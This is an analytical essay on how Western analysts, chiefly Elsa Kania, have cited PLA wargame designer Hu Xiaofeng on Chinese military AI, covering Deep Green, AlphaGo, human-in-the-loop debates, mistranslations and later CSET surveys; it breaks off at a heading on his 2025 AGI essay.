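# How Western analysts cite Hu Xiaofeng on the Chinese military's use of AI

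## Who Hu Xiaofeng is and what he wrote about AlphaGo, 1997 to 2016

Hu Xiaofeng (胡晓峰) is a major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He works at the PLA's National Defense University (NDU), the country's highest military academy. There he led the design of the PLA's computer wargames, which simulate conflicts to train commanders and test plans. Since the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in March 2016, he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI) and military command. His work includes a 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most tasks.

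Analysts outside China read Hu because he helped build the systems they want to understand and publishes under his own name in a field where the PLA discloses little. Elsa Kania drew on Chinese news reports, journals and patents for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but still found the military side of China's AI effort "relatively opaque". She also cautioned in a footnote that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, and that technical officers and operational commanders probably held different views. Hu's career lies on the technical side, so his articles are good evidence of what one well-placed systems engineer thought but weaker evidence of what the PLA had decided.

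### The wargame designer

*The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*, by Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, gave English readers an account of Hu's career when War on the Rocks published it in February 2015. Hu was among the first students in Qian Xuesen's systems engineering and mathematics department. Qian is the scientist credited with founding China's nuclear and space programs. In 1997 Hu moved from the National University of Defense Technology to the National Defense University (NDU) to take charge of computer wargaming, reportedly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

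Leaders did not trust the PLA's earlier wargame software and units did not want to use it, according to a Chinese assessment that Cheng quoted. Several academies and headquarters apparently ran their own wargaming centers, whose games had little in common, and programmers coordinated badly with the officers who were supposed to play. In 1999 the PLA decided to bring its warfighting laboratories and wargames into a single structure. It made the NDU the central institution and Hu the chief designer.

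Hu's team interviewed hundreds of officers across several military regions and wrote more than ten million lines of code. Its first product, apparently from the early 2000s, was "Whetstone", a series of models for training commanders to run a campaign. It linked players across a whole war zone over an internal network. The team then produced "Absolute Victory", the PLA's first strategic-level computer wargames, which included economic and political elements as well as military ones. In 2007 Hu apparently began work on a system to join the campaign and strategic levels.

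The PLA's purpose for these games is relevant to Hu's later interest in AI. Chinese writers complained that older wargames either followed a script or produced results that reflected somebody's opinion. The computerized games were supposed to let players act freely and then calculate the outcome. In Cheng's example, when a game showed high casualties, the players could look at the underlying algorithm to see why. The games also put commanders under time pressure and withheld information from them, to imitate the confusion of a real campaign.

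Much of this account rests on the Chinese press, and Cheng marks the weak points with "seems", "apparently" and "reportedly". Chinese newspapers profile decorated officers in order to praise them, so the outline of Hu's career is more reliable than the claims of his success. Cheng gives the figure of ten million lines of code without a hedge, but it measures effort rather than how well the games represent a war. His article appeared thirteen months before AlphaGo's victory and does not mention AI. It presented Hu to English readers in 2015 as a builder of simulations.

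### Intelligentization and the Go match

The PLA describes its modernization in stages. Informatization (信息化) means building information and communications technology into the forces. Intelligentization (智能化) is the next stage, in which AI enters weapons, command and training. Kania, drawing on Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatization department, describes an "information revolution" that runs from digitalization through networking to intelligentization. One reason for the last step was that sensors and networks produced more data than commanders' staffs could process.

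The word 智能化 has a looser meaning than its English translation suggests. Kania noted in 2017 that Chinese writers also use it as an adjective for any "smart" device, and in 2021 described the concept as hard to define and the PLA's use of it as somewhat inconsistent. A related term, "intelligent warfare", is the PLA's name for a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy, according to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 study by Pollpeter and Kerrigan for the American research organization CNA. An officer who writes about the 智能化 of a computer system may have that future in mind, or may simply mean adding AI to the system.

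AlphaGo publicly demonstrated the idea in March 2016, when the program, built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Later that year, Liu and Wu (2016) explained the result to Chinese engineers in *Interpretation of the artificial intelligence technology behind Alphago*. AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network, one to evaluate board positions and one to select moves. Kania (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the program learned from the games of human experts and then from games against itself, and that it found tactics human players had not anticipated.

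The PLA had not fought a war since its 1979 invasion of Vietnam, apart from the border clashes that followed, so it had few officers who had commanded in combat and little recent data on how its plans worked out. Kania directly links this lack of experience to the PLA's reliance on simulation and wargaming. AlphaGo had become stronger than any human opponent largely by playing against itself, which made it an attractive precedent for people whose knowledge of war came from simulations. Go has also long been associated with strategy in China, and one commentary that Kania quotes compares the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander.

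The extent of the enthusiasm is harder to establish. In April 2016 the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and its meaning for command decisions. That August the Joint Staff Department, the PLA's central staff organization, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that AlphaGo had shown the potential of AI in operational command, planning and decision support. As an institutional statement, this carries more weight than an officer's essay. Other claims rest on fewer sources. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化*, a 2017 essay also by Kania, reports that the PLA considered AlphaGo a turning point that showed AI could handle analysis comparable to that required in war, but the endnote for that sentence cites only a web article by Yuan Yi.

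The Strategy Bridge essay cites Chen Hanghui, not Hu, for the most quoted idea of the period, a battlefield "singularity" at which combat moves too fast for human thought. Chen's article is dated 18 March 2016. Some PLA writers expected very fast combat to push commanders from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". A human in the loop approves each action by a machine, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" takes no part. In 2017, Kania treated the consequences for human control as an open question.

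PLA researchers also recognized that war differs from Go in important ways. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules do not change, and a program can generate as many games as computing time allows. Kania reports Chinese concerns that machine learning needs large amounts of operational data, that a military struggles to collect such data even about itself, and that data about an opponent is scarcer still. She also reports a belief that the creative part of command would be hard to automate for some time. She presents these as the views of PLA researchers and Chinese defense experts in general.

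### What Deep Green was meant to do

Before AlphaGo, Chinese officers already had an American example in Deep Green, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess Deep Green Models Rapid Change for Combat Commanders* identifies Colonel John Surdu as the program's manager. The institute had a $5.9 million share of the work. Kania's two longer texts of 2017 date the program to the mid-2000s, which is slightly too early, since DARPA did not ask industry for proposals until July 2007.

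Deep Green was a design for decision-support software, which gives a commander forecasts, options or recommendations but leaves the decision to the commander. The commander would first sketch a plan by hand and explain it aloud. A component called Commander's Associate would interpret the drawing and speech and, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, convert them into a course of action for a brigade. It would also fill in details the commander had left out.

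The software would then collect and combine such options for every side in the fight, including the enemy. Blitzkrieg, a new kind of combat model, would use these combinations to generate "many qualitatively different possible futures", according to DARPA's solicitation, quoted in Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007). Its purpose was to show the staff a range of ways the battle could go, so that they would not prepare only for the outcome they expected.

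Another component, Crystal Ball, would compare those futures with reports from the operation as it unfolded. It would rate the possible outcomes by how useful they were and how much flexibility they left, according to Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007). If the system detected that the battle was drifting towards a bad outcome, it would prompt the commander to develop alternatives while there was still time to use them. DARPA's stated aim was that a commander should rarely run out of options.

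The commander would then receive the results and could explore "what if" questions before choosing. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, published the example of a commander who knows that blowing up a bridge stops anyone from crossing it. The computer would add the later effects, such as cutting off supplies to friendly troops and keeping residents from getting to work.

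The military advantage was speed. American and Chinese officers both use the "OODA loop" of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, a cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster forces its opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed. Deep Green was supposed to gain this speed by planning in advance, so that the commander would choose among prepared options when the situation shifted.

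Deep Green's forecasts would be wrong, however quickly they arrived, if Blitzkrieg's combat model misjudged how units fight or if nobody had sketched what the enemy actually did next. Wargame designers knew this problem, because a wargame contains the same kind of model. *A Study on Impact of "Deep Green" on Command and Control* (Zhou, Huang and Huang, 2013), written at Hu's former institution, the National University of Defense Technology, described the program as simulation embedded in a command system. The paper was published three years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so the PLA's interest in machines that help commanders decide is older than its interest in AlphaGo.

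### What Hu wrote in 2016

Hu's article for *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, appeared on 24 March 2016, nine days after the last game of the match. Its title, 人机博弈：谁是未来战争"大赢家", translates roughly as "Human–machine contest: who will be the 'big winner' of future war?" The newspaper prints both official statements and signed essays by officers, which differ in authority. Searches do not turn up the article's text, so it is unclear how Hu answered the question in the title.

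The lecture that followed was posted on a website on 13 July 2016 under the title 指挥信息系统的智能化挑战, or "The challenge of making command information systems intelligent". Its text does not turn up in searches either. English readers have only an endnote in The Strategy Bridge essay, which recommends the lecture as an "extensive analysis" of Deep Green. The endnote establishes the lecture's subject, but not what Hu thought AlphaGo had proved, how he believed war differs from Go, or which decisions he reserved for the commander. The two titles are not enough evidence to attribute a position to him on those points.

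Hu's title in the endnote also changes in translation. The Chinese heading gives him one job, 中国兵棋工程总师, meaning chief engineer, or chief designer, of China's wargame project. The English version calls him both "Chief Engineer" and "General Manager of China's Bingqi Program". *Bingqi* is the Chinese word for wargame, but a reader without Chinese could take it for the name of a separate military program with Hu as its administrator. A later Chinese translation of another Kania article, from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, describes him more plainly as chief designer of the NDU's strategic and campaign wargame system.

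Hu remained interested in Deep Green that year. He and a co-author also published a four-page article on the program's lessons in the first 2016 issue of a Chinese journal on command and control.

*Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2016) preserves more of the argument. The journal *Control Theory & Applications* published it in December. Hu is the third of five authors, all from the NDU department for information operations and command training. They submitted the paper on 30 June, two weeks before the lecture appeared online. The paper and the lecture cover the same subject, and both have the word "challenge" in their titles.

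According to the abstract, military information systems had made great progress in recent decades but were now held back by the lack of machines that could understand, reason and decide. The authors use Deep Green as their main example of an attempt to solve this problem, and they discuss both its progress and its shortcomings. They see deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, as the development that had changed the prospects. AlphaGo used this technique, although the abstract does not mention the program. The authors distinguish war from simpler problems by its complexity, since modern operations involve many interacting forces and systems, and they list technologies that still needed a breakthrough before AI could cope with them.

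They also ran an experiment that applied deep learning to data from NDU wargame exercises to assess the threat that a combat force posed and to judge whether a situation was favorable. A staff makes both judgments before the commander decides anything. The abstract neither claims that the software selected a course of action nor discusses how much authority a commander should give up.

When AlphaGo played against itself, it was playing real Go, but a network trained on a wargame learns how the wargame behaves, including whatever its designers assumed about weapons, morale and the enemy. Even if the network learned to recognize who was winning in the NDU's simulation, that would not show it could do so in a war, and the PLA had no recent war to check it against.

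In the Chinese abstract, Guo and colleagues write that they had "preliminarily" (初步) achieved these judgments with wargame data, and that the work showed "potential" (潜在) value. The English abstract printed beneath it leaves out both qualifications and does not mention the wargame data. It refers instead to the "advantage and feasibility" of the methods. The English title also translates 智能化 as "intelligent", where American analysts would soon write "intelligentized".

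## How "Battlefield Singularity" used Hu in 2017

Kania cites three of Hu's 2016 works in the endnotes of *Battlefield Singularity*, published in November 2017: the March essay in *PLA Daily*, the July lecture and the December paper on military information systems. She also names him in two passages of the main text, one on wargames and one on decision support. Both describe his work without quoting him.

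Kania published two shorter articles in June 2017. The first, on AlphaGo, does not name Hu. The second, an essay for The Strategy Bridge published three days later, mentions him only in an endnote that recommends his lecture on Deep Green. By November, in "Battlefield Singularity", she was presenting him as a researcher whose own projects mattered.

### The two passages and their sources

The first passage, on page 28, concerns simulation and training. Kania writes that computer wargaming under Hu's leadership, including campaign- and strategic-level exercises, had received high-level support. She cites Dean Cheng's 2015 article in War on the Rocks, which supports the sentence well but does not discuss AI. The report therefore needs another source for what Hu was doing with AI.

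That source is not by Hu. Kania writes that Hu and other PLA researchers were working on adding AI to the wargames, to make them more realistic and to create an artificially intelligent blue force, the side that plays the enemy. She cites a 2015 paper from a marine academy for the other researchers, and an article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya in the July 2016 issue of *China Military Science* for the blue force (note 220).

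Guo and Si were in a good position to know about Hu's work. Both were at the NDU, where Guo directed the department for information operations and command training, and Hu had served as that department's deputy director. Si also works on wargames. *Challenges and Reflection on Next-generation Large-scale Computer Wargame System* (Si and Wang, 2021) later proposed a design for such a system. The July 2016 article may therefore describe Hu's project, Si's, or one they shared. The endnote gives only the authors, title and date, so it doesn't establish that the AI blue force was Hu's idea.

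An AI blue force also has little direct bearing on autonomy in war. It would command simulated units to give officers in training an unscripted opponent. A badly designed one could teach them the wrong lessons, but it would not control real weapons. The same passage reports a 2017 contest in which an AI system beat human teams, but Kania does not connect Hu with it.

On page 29 she writes that the PLA simulates complex battlefield situations in peacetime to avoid defeat in war. She doesn't name Hu in that sentence, but in note 227 she says that another NDU academic confirmed in conversation that Hu was doing research "in this area". She doesn't name the academic or give the date. The conversation is a useful check on the published sources, but it confirms only that a wargame designer was still working on simulation.

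The second passage, on page 30, is closer to Hu's own writing. Kania says he had started to focus on simulating intelligentized warfare and on intelligent assistance for command decisions, citing his March essay. She adds that his recent research had closely examined Deep Green, citing the lecture and the December paper. Both citations fit, but she does not mention the paper's experiment with data from NDU wargames, which shows more concretely than a newspaper essay what Hu's department was trying to do with AI.

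Kania infers from the PLA's apparent interest in Deep Green that PLA researchers could develop a comparable system. In note 242, she says an NDU academic had asked her about the program, which she took as further confirmation of that interest. One academic's question is evidence of curiosity at the NDU, but it does not show that anyone had approved or funded a Chinese equivalent.

To describe progress on actual command software, Kania relies on reports about Liu Zhong of the National University of Defense Technology rather than on Hu. Liu's team had worked on command systems since 2006. Chinese media reported that it had completed a new one by December 2015 and that some units had received it, at least for experiments. Kania cautions that there was no detailed information on what the system could do. Chinese media had praised Liu extensively, so these accounts have the same weakness as the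 newspaper profiles behind Cheng's article.

"Battlefield Singularity" gives its fullest account of Hu in note 88, attached to a sentence about Deep Green. According to the note, he was a visiting scholar at the University of California from roughly 1987 to 1990, researching artificial intelligence, and later directed the NDU's Simulation Training Center. The report gives no separate source for this biography. If it is right, Hu had worked on AI a quarter of a century before AlphaGo and was returning to the subject in his March 2016 essay.

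Hu does not appear in pages 35 to 46, where Kania compares the American and Chinese approaches, makes recommendations and concludes, or in the appendix on Chinese research institutions, which does not list the NDU. A search for his surname finds four other people in the endnotes. The easiest to confuse with him is Hu Xiaobo, who wrote a *PLA Daily* commentary on AI in training. Kania cites it in note 229, two notes after the one on Hu Xiaofeng's current research.

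### The authors behind the claims on autonomy

The "singularity" of the report's title comes from Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", but all four of her endnotes on it (16 and 91 to 93) cite the same article by Chen. Other officers may have agreed with him, but the report does not document this. Later accounts could omit the idea's Chinese origin. Paul Scharre wrote the preface to Kania's report, but the summary printed above his *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, presents "singularity" as his own term for a war too fast for humans to follow.

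In Chen's scenario, as Kania summarizes it, AI speeds up decisions until a commander can no longer take part in each one. Intelligent machines do most of the fighting, while people remain as planners, administrators and commanders and keep the ultimate authority to decide. This puts the human on the loop rather than out of it. Human control would still be weaker than when a person approves each action, because a supervisor who cannot follow the fighting may intervene too late.

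Guo and Si's article supports more of the report's argument about command than anything by Hu does. Kania cites it six times, including for the sentence on Hu's blue force. She also cites it for the idea that faster combat could make commanders rely more on AI, the belief among prominent PLA thinkers that AI's entry into command decisions is inevitable, and the claim that a "command brain" would be a core capability in future war. The report does not attribute these views to Hu, but a reader could easily do so because they share a source with the sentence on his blue force.

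The main doubts about automated command come from Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, who asked in *PLA Daily* in June 2017 whether AI could replace commanders. Kania draws on their article for the concern that operational data is scarce and the belief that the "art of command" would be hard to automate for the time being. She also takes from it the comparison of the Go board to a battlefield and the argument that AI could compensate for a commander's physical and psychological shortcomings.

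For autonomous weapons, Kania had an official text in the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The dictionary has more institutional authority than an officer's essay, and its entry shows that the PLA had a name for such weapons five years before AlphaGo's victory. The definition does not specify who must authorize an attack, so it does not establish how much human control the PLA intended to keep.

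### Would the PLA take humans out of the loop?

In her executive summary, Kania infers that the PLA could be less averse than the United States to taking humans out of the loop if this brought an advantage. On page 18 she goes further, writing that some in the PLA recognized that the cognitive demands of future war could require taking humans out of the loop. She cites no source for either sentence. In footnote x, attached to the second, she writes that PLA thinkers discussed the possibility openly, but she does not name any of them. Among the sources she cites elsewhere, Chen Hanghui's article comes closest to supporting the claim, but by her own summary, the commander it describes stays on the loop.

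She reasons mainly from how the PLA is organized. Senior commanders tend to keep decisions for themselves, and information technology has made it easier for them to bypass intermediate headquarters and direct small units, a practice known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). If they distrust their subordinates, they may come to prefer software. In The Strategy Bridge in June, she took the argument only in this direction.

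By November Kania had added the opposite possibility, that leaders who are reluctant to delegate to officers may also be reluctant to delegate to machines. This weakens the inference considerably, because the same reluctance could lead to either outcome. The evidence for that reluctance is also thin. In note 105 she says that very few analyses explicitly address Chinese command culture.

Kania also cited Chinese evidence that pointed away from full autonomy. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine. His post made him a more authoritative source on research priorities than Chen or Hu. Partly because of this evidence, she thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon.

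At the United Nations in December 2016, China had called for international law to regulate fully autonomous weapons. Kania was skeptical that this would restrain the PLA, which had little experience in applying the laws of armed conflict and tended to use law as a means of struggle. Her skepticism is reasonable, but China's diplomatic position is still not evidence that the PLA wanted such weapons.

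The bluntest prediction of full automation in "Battlefield Singularity" comes from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected authoritarian regimes to "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they saw people as weaknesses. Kania took the quotation from a news article about a Russian weapons maker, and it is not evidence of what Chinese officers thought. After quoting Work, she wrote that it was too early to draw a clear conclusion about the PLA.

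Most of her caveats are less prominent than the inference. In footnote x, she writes that the PLA was unlikely to have a consensus on taking humans out of the loop, and that its culture and organization could work against the idea. In footnote p, she draws on conversations with PLA academics, including some from the NDU, to report that instructors had begun to teach the possible effects of AI on warfare but that there was no coherent, agreed theory. She describes her research as extensive but not comprehensive in her note on method, and calls her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative" in her conclusion. The executive summary uses the words "could" and "likely" but leaves out most of these caveats.

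Kania's warning in footnote c about differences between technical and command officers is especially relevant to Hu. Even a clear statement from him in favor of autonomous weapons would not have shown that operational commanders agreed, and she cites no such statement. The work she attributes to him consists of training simulations and software that helps a commander decide, neither of which requires the PLA to take humans out of the loop.

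Hu's research is more relevant to a problem that Kania raises about the American military on page 37. She asks whether a person who makes a targeting decision is adequately in the loop if machine learning has processed most of the intelligence behind it. A software error, or an enemy's corruption of the data, could mislead that person even if the machine had no authority. The December 2016 paper that Hu co-wrote tested AI on judgments that come before such a decision, including the threat posed by a combat force. The report does not connect his work to this problem of human control, but the connection requires no assumption about what he thought of autonomous weapons.

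### Three translation problems

The simplest problem is a wrong character in footnote j. Kania correctly explains there that *bingqi tuiyan* refers to wargaming, but prints the phrase as 兵器推演, using 兵器 ("weapon") instead of 兵棋 ("wargame"). Both words are written *bingqi* in Latin letters without tone marks, so this is probably a typing error. The PLA's newspaper uses 兵器 to mean "weapon" in a page on the history of war from cold weapons to firearms (81.cn, 2019). Kania prints 兵棋 correctly in her endnotes, and the error does not affect anything she says about Hu.

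Kania's English for the correct term is less consistent and could cause more confusion. The word 推演 means to play out or work through a situation, but she often translates it as "deduction", which suggests a logical proof. The same Chinese contest name becomes "Bingqi Deduction Contest" in note 221 and "War-Gaming Major Competition" in note 222, so a reader who doesn't know Chinese could take them for two events. Later publications use plainer English. CICC's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025) uses "wargame" for the 兵棋推演 in its Chinese title, and the English abstract of Hu and Qi's *Intelligent Wargaming System* (2021) uses "wargaming system".

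Notes 88 and 240 repeat the double job title from the June essay, "Chief Engineer" and "General Manager". "General Manager" is a mistranslation of 总师 that changes the meaning somewhat, by turning a designer into an administrator. Note 88 also describes Hu as a professor of simulation and systems engineering, which makes the error less misleading. The error has no bearing on his views about AI.

The word 博弈 in the title of Hu's March essay is harder to translate. Kania renders 人机博弈 as "The Man-Machine Game", a legitimate choice. The Chinese word can mean a board game such as Go, a contest between rivals, or the strategic interaction studied in game theory, where each side's best move depends on what the other does. In *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, PLA analysts Wang and Dotson (2019) also used "game" for 算法博弈, an NDU officer's term for a way of using AI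 in future conflict. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use the technical sense in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, which lists 博弈学习, or "game learning", among its keywords.

To an English reader, "game" suggests an essay about the AlphaGo match, while "contest" suggests a rivalry between humans and machines that could continue in war. Hu was writing about future war just after the match, so he probably intended both meanings. "Contest" keeps both but loses the link to game theory.

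Hu's title also used a less warlike word than the title of the *China Military Science* workshop, but the report's English translations don't show this. The workshop's title used 人机大战, a phrase Chinese writers often applied to the Go match. Kania translated it in June as the "great war of man and machine", but in the November report uses "game" for both this phrase and Hu's 博弈.

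## What later studies took from Hu, 2018 to 2024

Kania wrote about Hu again in April 2019, in *Learning Without Fighting*, an article on the PLA's use of AI in wargames. It appeared in China Brief, which is published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization. She named Hu as the officer in charge of the NDU's progress.

In the article, Kania writes that the NDU had in recent years taken the lead in developing more advanced wargaming techniques under Hu's leadership. She adds that Hu was "currently exploring the integration of AI into wargaming" and examining new directions for decision support. She does not quite say that he led an AI wargaming program, although a quick reader could easily think she does.

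Kania cites no separate source for the sentence on Hu. For the previous sentence, on the NDU's lead, she links to Cheng's 2015 article in War on the Rocks, which she had also used in 2017. Cheng's article supports the claim that Hu led the NDU's wargaming. It supports "in recent years" less well, since it mostly describes work from 1999 to 2007, and it doesn't support the claim about AI at all.

Kania's 2017 report gave more evidence about the AI work, including the article by Guo and Si, Hu's own 2016 publications and a conversation with an NDU academic. She left all of this out of the 2019 passage. She may have had newer information about what Hu was "currently" doing, but his latest dated publication in the 2017 report was from December 2016.

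In 2017 Kania discussed the artificially intelligent blue force as a way to make training more realistic. In China Brief she suggested that it could also help the PLA evaluate the military balance against a powerful adversary. Mistakes would matter more there, because an unrealistic blue force could mislead leaders into expecting to win a war they would lose. At the end of the article, Kania asked whether the uncertainties of intelligentized warfare could make such miscalculations more likely.

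### The Prophet contests

The best-documented AI wargaming in the 2019 article comes from other institutions. In September 2017 the China Institute of Command and Control co-sponsored a national forum on AI and wargaming at the NDU's Joint Operations Academy. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body, brought a program called Prophet 1.0 (先知1.0). The program played without human intervention and beat the human teams seven to one. In December it beat top teams three to one in another round.

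Neither China Brief nor the 2017 report connects Hu with the program Prophet. In Kania's account, the only overlap is that Hu worked at the NDU, which hosted the September forum, and she names the Institute of Automation as Prophet's developer. Her paragraph on Prophet directly follows the one on Hu, so readers could easily credit him with the result by mistake.

The scores also come from very few games. If two sides are evenly matched and each game is independent, a given side will win at least three games out of four about 31 percent of the time. The September score is stronger evidence, since that side would win at least seven out of eight only about 3.5 percent of the time. Neither score shows how well the program would have done in another scenario. Kania writes that the organizers planned to move from simpler land warfare scenarios to naval, air and cyber ones.

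Other contests followed in 2018. In April the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets, held one called "Decisive Victory". An "AI commander program" named Xiao Yi reportedly beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two. Between September and December, universities, research institutes and companies entered programs in a competition that used the Prophet name. Programs played against people and against each other, and the organizers described the contest as an open platform for improving both.

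Kania considered the contests a proof of concept that could generate data for training better programs, which might eventually help the PLA build decision support for real commanders. She also warned that moving from these games to the battlefield would "inevitably prove challenging" because combat is much more complex, and she asked whether the PLA might overestimate how well the lessons would transfer. Her warning also applies to the phrase "no human intervention". Letting a program play a wargame by itself is a normal way to test it, and is very little evidence of whether the PLA would let a weapon act by itself.

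The article cites a much better source on official interest than either Hu or the contests, the national AI plan published in July 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet. The plan called for new AI technologies to support command decisions, "military deductions" (军事推演) and defense equipment. Kania explains in brackets that "deductions" here covers wargaming and operations research, which removes most of the confusion the word could have caused in her 2017 report. The plan shows that the government wanted AI in wargames, but not how well any of them worked.

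### One lecture and one speech

In 2021 Kania published a longer academic article on AI and Chinese military innovation. Kania names Hu once in the notes, as the speaker of the July 2016 lecture on command information systems, and gives the same double job title as before. The adjacent notes concern the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institution, and its recruitment of scientists. Hu had published a good deal by then, but the only work of Hu's cited in the notes is the five-year-old lecture.

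She again cited Chen Hanghui's March 2016 article for the most dramatic claims about autonomy, this time warning more clearly that she did not consider it official or entirely authoritative. She did believe that similar sentiments recurred in other Chinese military writing. She also pointed out that the terms for humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop came from American debates, which the PLA follows closely. A Chinese officer who writes that commanders will move "on the loop" may therefore be reporting an American idea, and translating the phrase back into English can make it look like a Chinese policy.

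For wargaming, the 2021 notes cite her own China Brief article. The references on Hu's leadership lead from 2021 to 2019, then to Cheng in 2015 and finally to the Chinese press. This is one body of evidence about Hu's career, however many publications repeat it.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi's remarks to Chinese state television in October 2017 have been cited in a similar way. Liu called military intelligentization an opportunity for 弯道超车, a motor-racing image of one car passing another on the inside of a bend. Kania cited the remarks in 2021. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, also quotes them, and his endnote has the same web address and almost exactly the same English headline as hers. Two endnotes later he cites her testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, for the claim that intelligentization has become the "lodestar"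 of PLA modernization. Both citations of Liu refer to the same interview, so they should not be counted as two separate indications of what the PLA thinks.

### Reading many authors instead of one

Bresnick's main evidence comes from other sources. He works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has tried to reduce the dependence on a few prominent officers by reading Chinese journal articles in bulk. In an earlier CSET study, from 2020, Ryan Fedasiuk covered 58 articles written between 2016 and 2020 by officers, defense engineers and academics. He argued that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI development is actually going, and that critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", so he wanted to hear from people involved in the daily work. Hu seems to qualify, as a general who spent his career designing software,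 but the study's executive summary names no individual Chinese author.

The experts in the 2020 study expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of enemy forces. Most also thought it would make miscalculation or escalation more likely and retaliation harder, and so undermine strategic stability, the condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to strike first. They worried about specific American systems, including a long-range anti-ship missile and software for decision support and training. Their concern about this software, which is close to Hu's own field, suggests that Chinese readers saw it as a threat as well as a model.

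CSET also found that these experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. The PLA's long interest in Deep Green could be an example, although the 2016 paper Hu co-wrote noted the program's shortcomings.

Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. He does not mention Hu in his main text. Apart from Liu, he mostly identifies the writers he cites by institution or simply as "experts". That makes sense for a survey, but readers cannot tell whose opinion carries weight. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry employees wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The remaining 11 came from ministries, other companies or authors with no stated affiliation.

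Some of these authors feared that commanders would not trust a recommendation if the software could not explain it, while others feared automation bias, in which people trust a machine too readily. Another concern was that poorly explained algorithms would be dangerous in nuclear command or early warning. Several authors connected unreliable AI with accidental escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces. Bresnick notes that these concerns contradict some American accounts of Chinese attitudes. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the PLA is unusually relaxed about removing people from decisions.

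Bresnick chose the 59 papers because they discussed barriers, so they were bound to contain more doubts than Chinese military writing as a whole. He does not claim that the writers had any influence within the PLA, and he warns that self-censorship and state censorship may have affected what they published. The study is good evidence that Chinese specialists expressed these worries in print, but it does not show how common the worries were among commanders.

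The papers suggest that one motive for autonomy, which receives little attention in the debate over Chen's "singularity", is to keep unmanned vehicles useful when they lose contact with their operators. An enemy can jam a drone's link to its operator, and radio hardly works under water. Some authors concluded that unmanned vehicles therefore needed more autonomy, while others preferred to improve the communications. The case for autonomy here is an engineering argument that would be familiar to engineers in any navy and requires no theory about Chinese command culture.

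The authors' complaints about data are more directly relevant to Hu's work. They noted that China had no recent war to learn from, that its exercises lacked the intensity of real combat, and that some military records still existed only on paper. Some authors doubted that data from training environments would be much use in an actual war. The same doubt applies to the NDU's 2016 experiment with wargame data and to Kania's expectation that AI contests would produce valuable data. Others were more hopeful and recommended simulating more data or using methods that learn from small samples.

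Hu is probably missing from the study because of how Bresnick searched. He looked for articles whose titles or abstracts combined "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with terms for deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, or "artificial intelligence" with "weapon". He did not search for "wargame" or "command". (His appendix also prints 威慑, "deterrence", as the Chinese for "nuclear weapons", which may only be a copying mistake.) A search like this finds people who write about weapons and nuclear risk but will miss most people who write about simulation, however senior they are.

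### What Hu was writing in 2021

In September 2021, in the middle of the period that Bresnick covered, Hu and Qi published a paper in the *Journal of System Simulation* on what would have to change in the next generation of wargaming systems. The English abstract does not mention weapons, deterrence or stability, so Bresnick's search terms would probably not have matched it.

The paper's central claim is that wargaming systems will become intelligent and that the most significant feature of this intelligence is "the modeling of cognition". A conventional wargame can calculate how far a unit moves, what its sensors detect and how much damage a missile does. Cognition covers how a commander forms a picture of the situation, decides what the enemy intends and chooses a response. Physical models can be checked against trials on a test range, but there is no comparable trial for how an enemy general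 will think in a crisis. According to the abstract, the difficulty of modeling cognition is one of the paper's main subjects.

The Prophet contests tested a different problem. A program can win a wargame by exploiting a flaw in the rules or making moves that no human opponent would make. Such a program would fail as a blue force, which has to behave as the enemy plausibly would. Analysts who measure progress by the score between humans and machines could therefore miss the part of the work that Hu considered most important.

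Hu and Qi are also more cautious about timing in the abstract than Kania's "currently exploring" might suggest. They describe ways to upgrade the existing system's models, overall design, testing and what the English text calls "wargaming ecology", probably meaning the wider community and tools around it. They offer these as direction and reference for a next-generation system, so five years after AlphaGo's victory, Hu, the PLA's best-known wargame designer, still described an intelligent wargame as something to be built.

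## Hu's 2025 essay on AGI and its English readers

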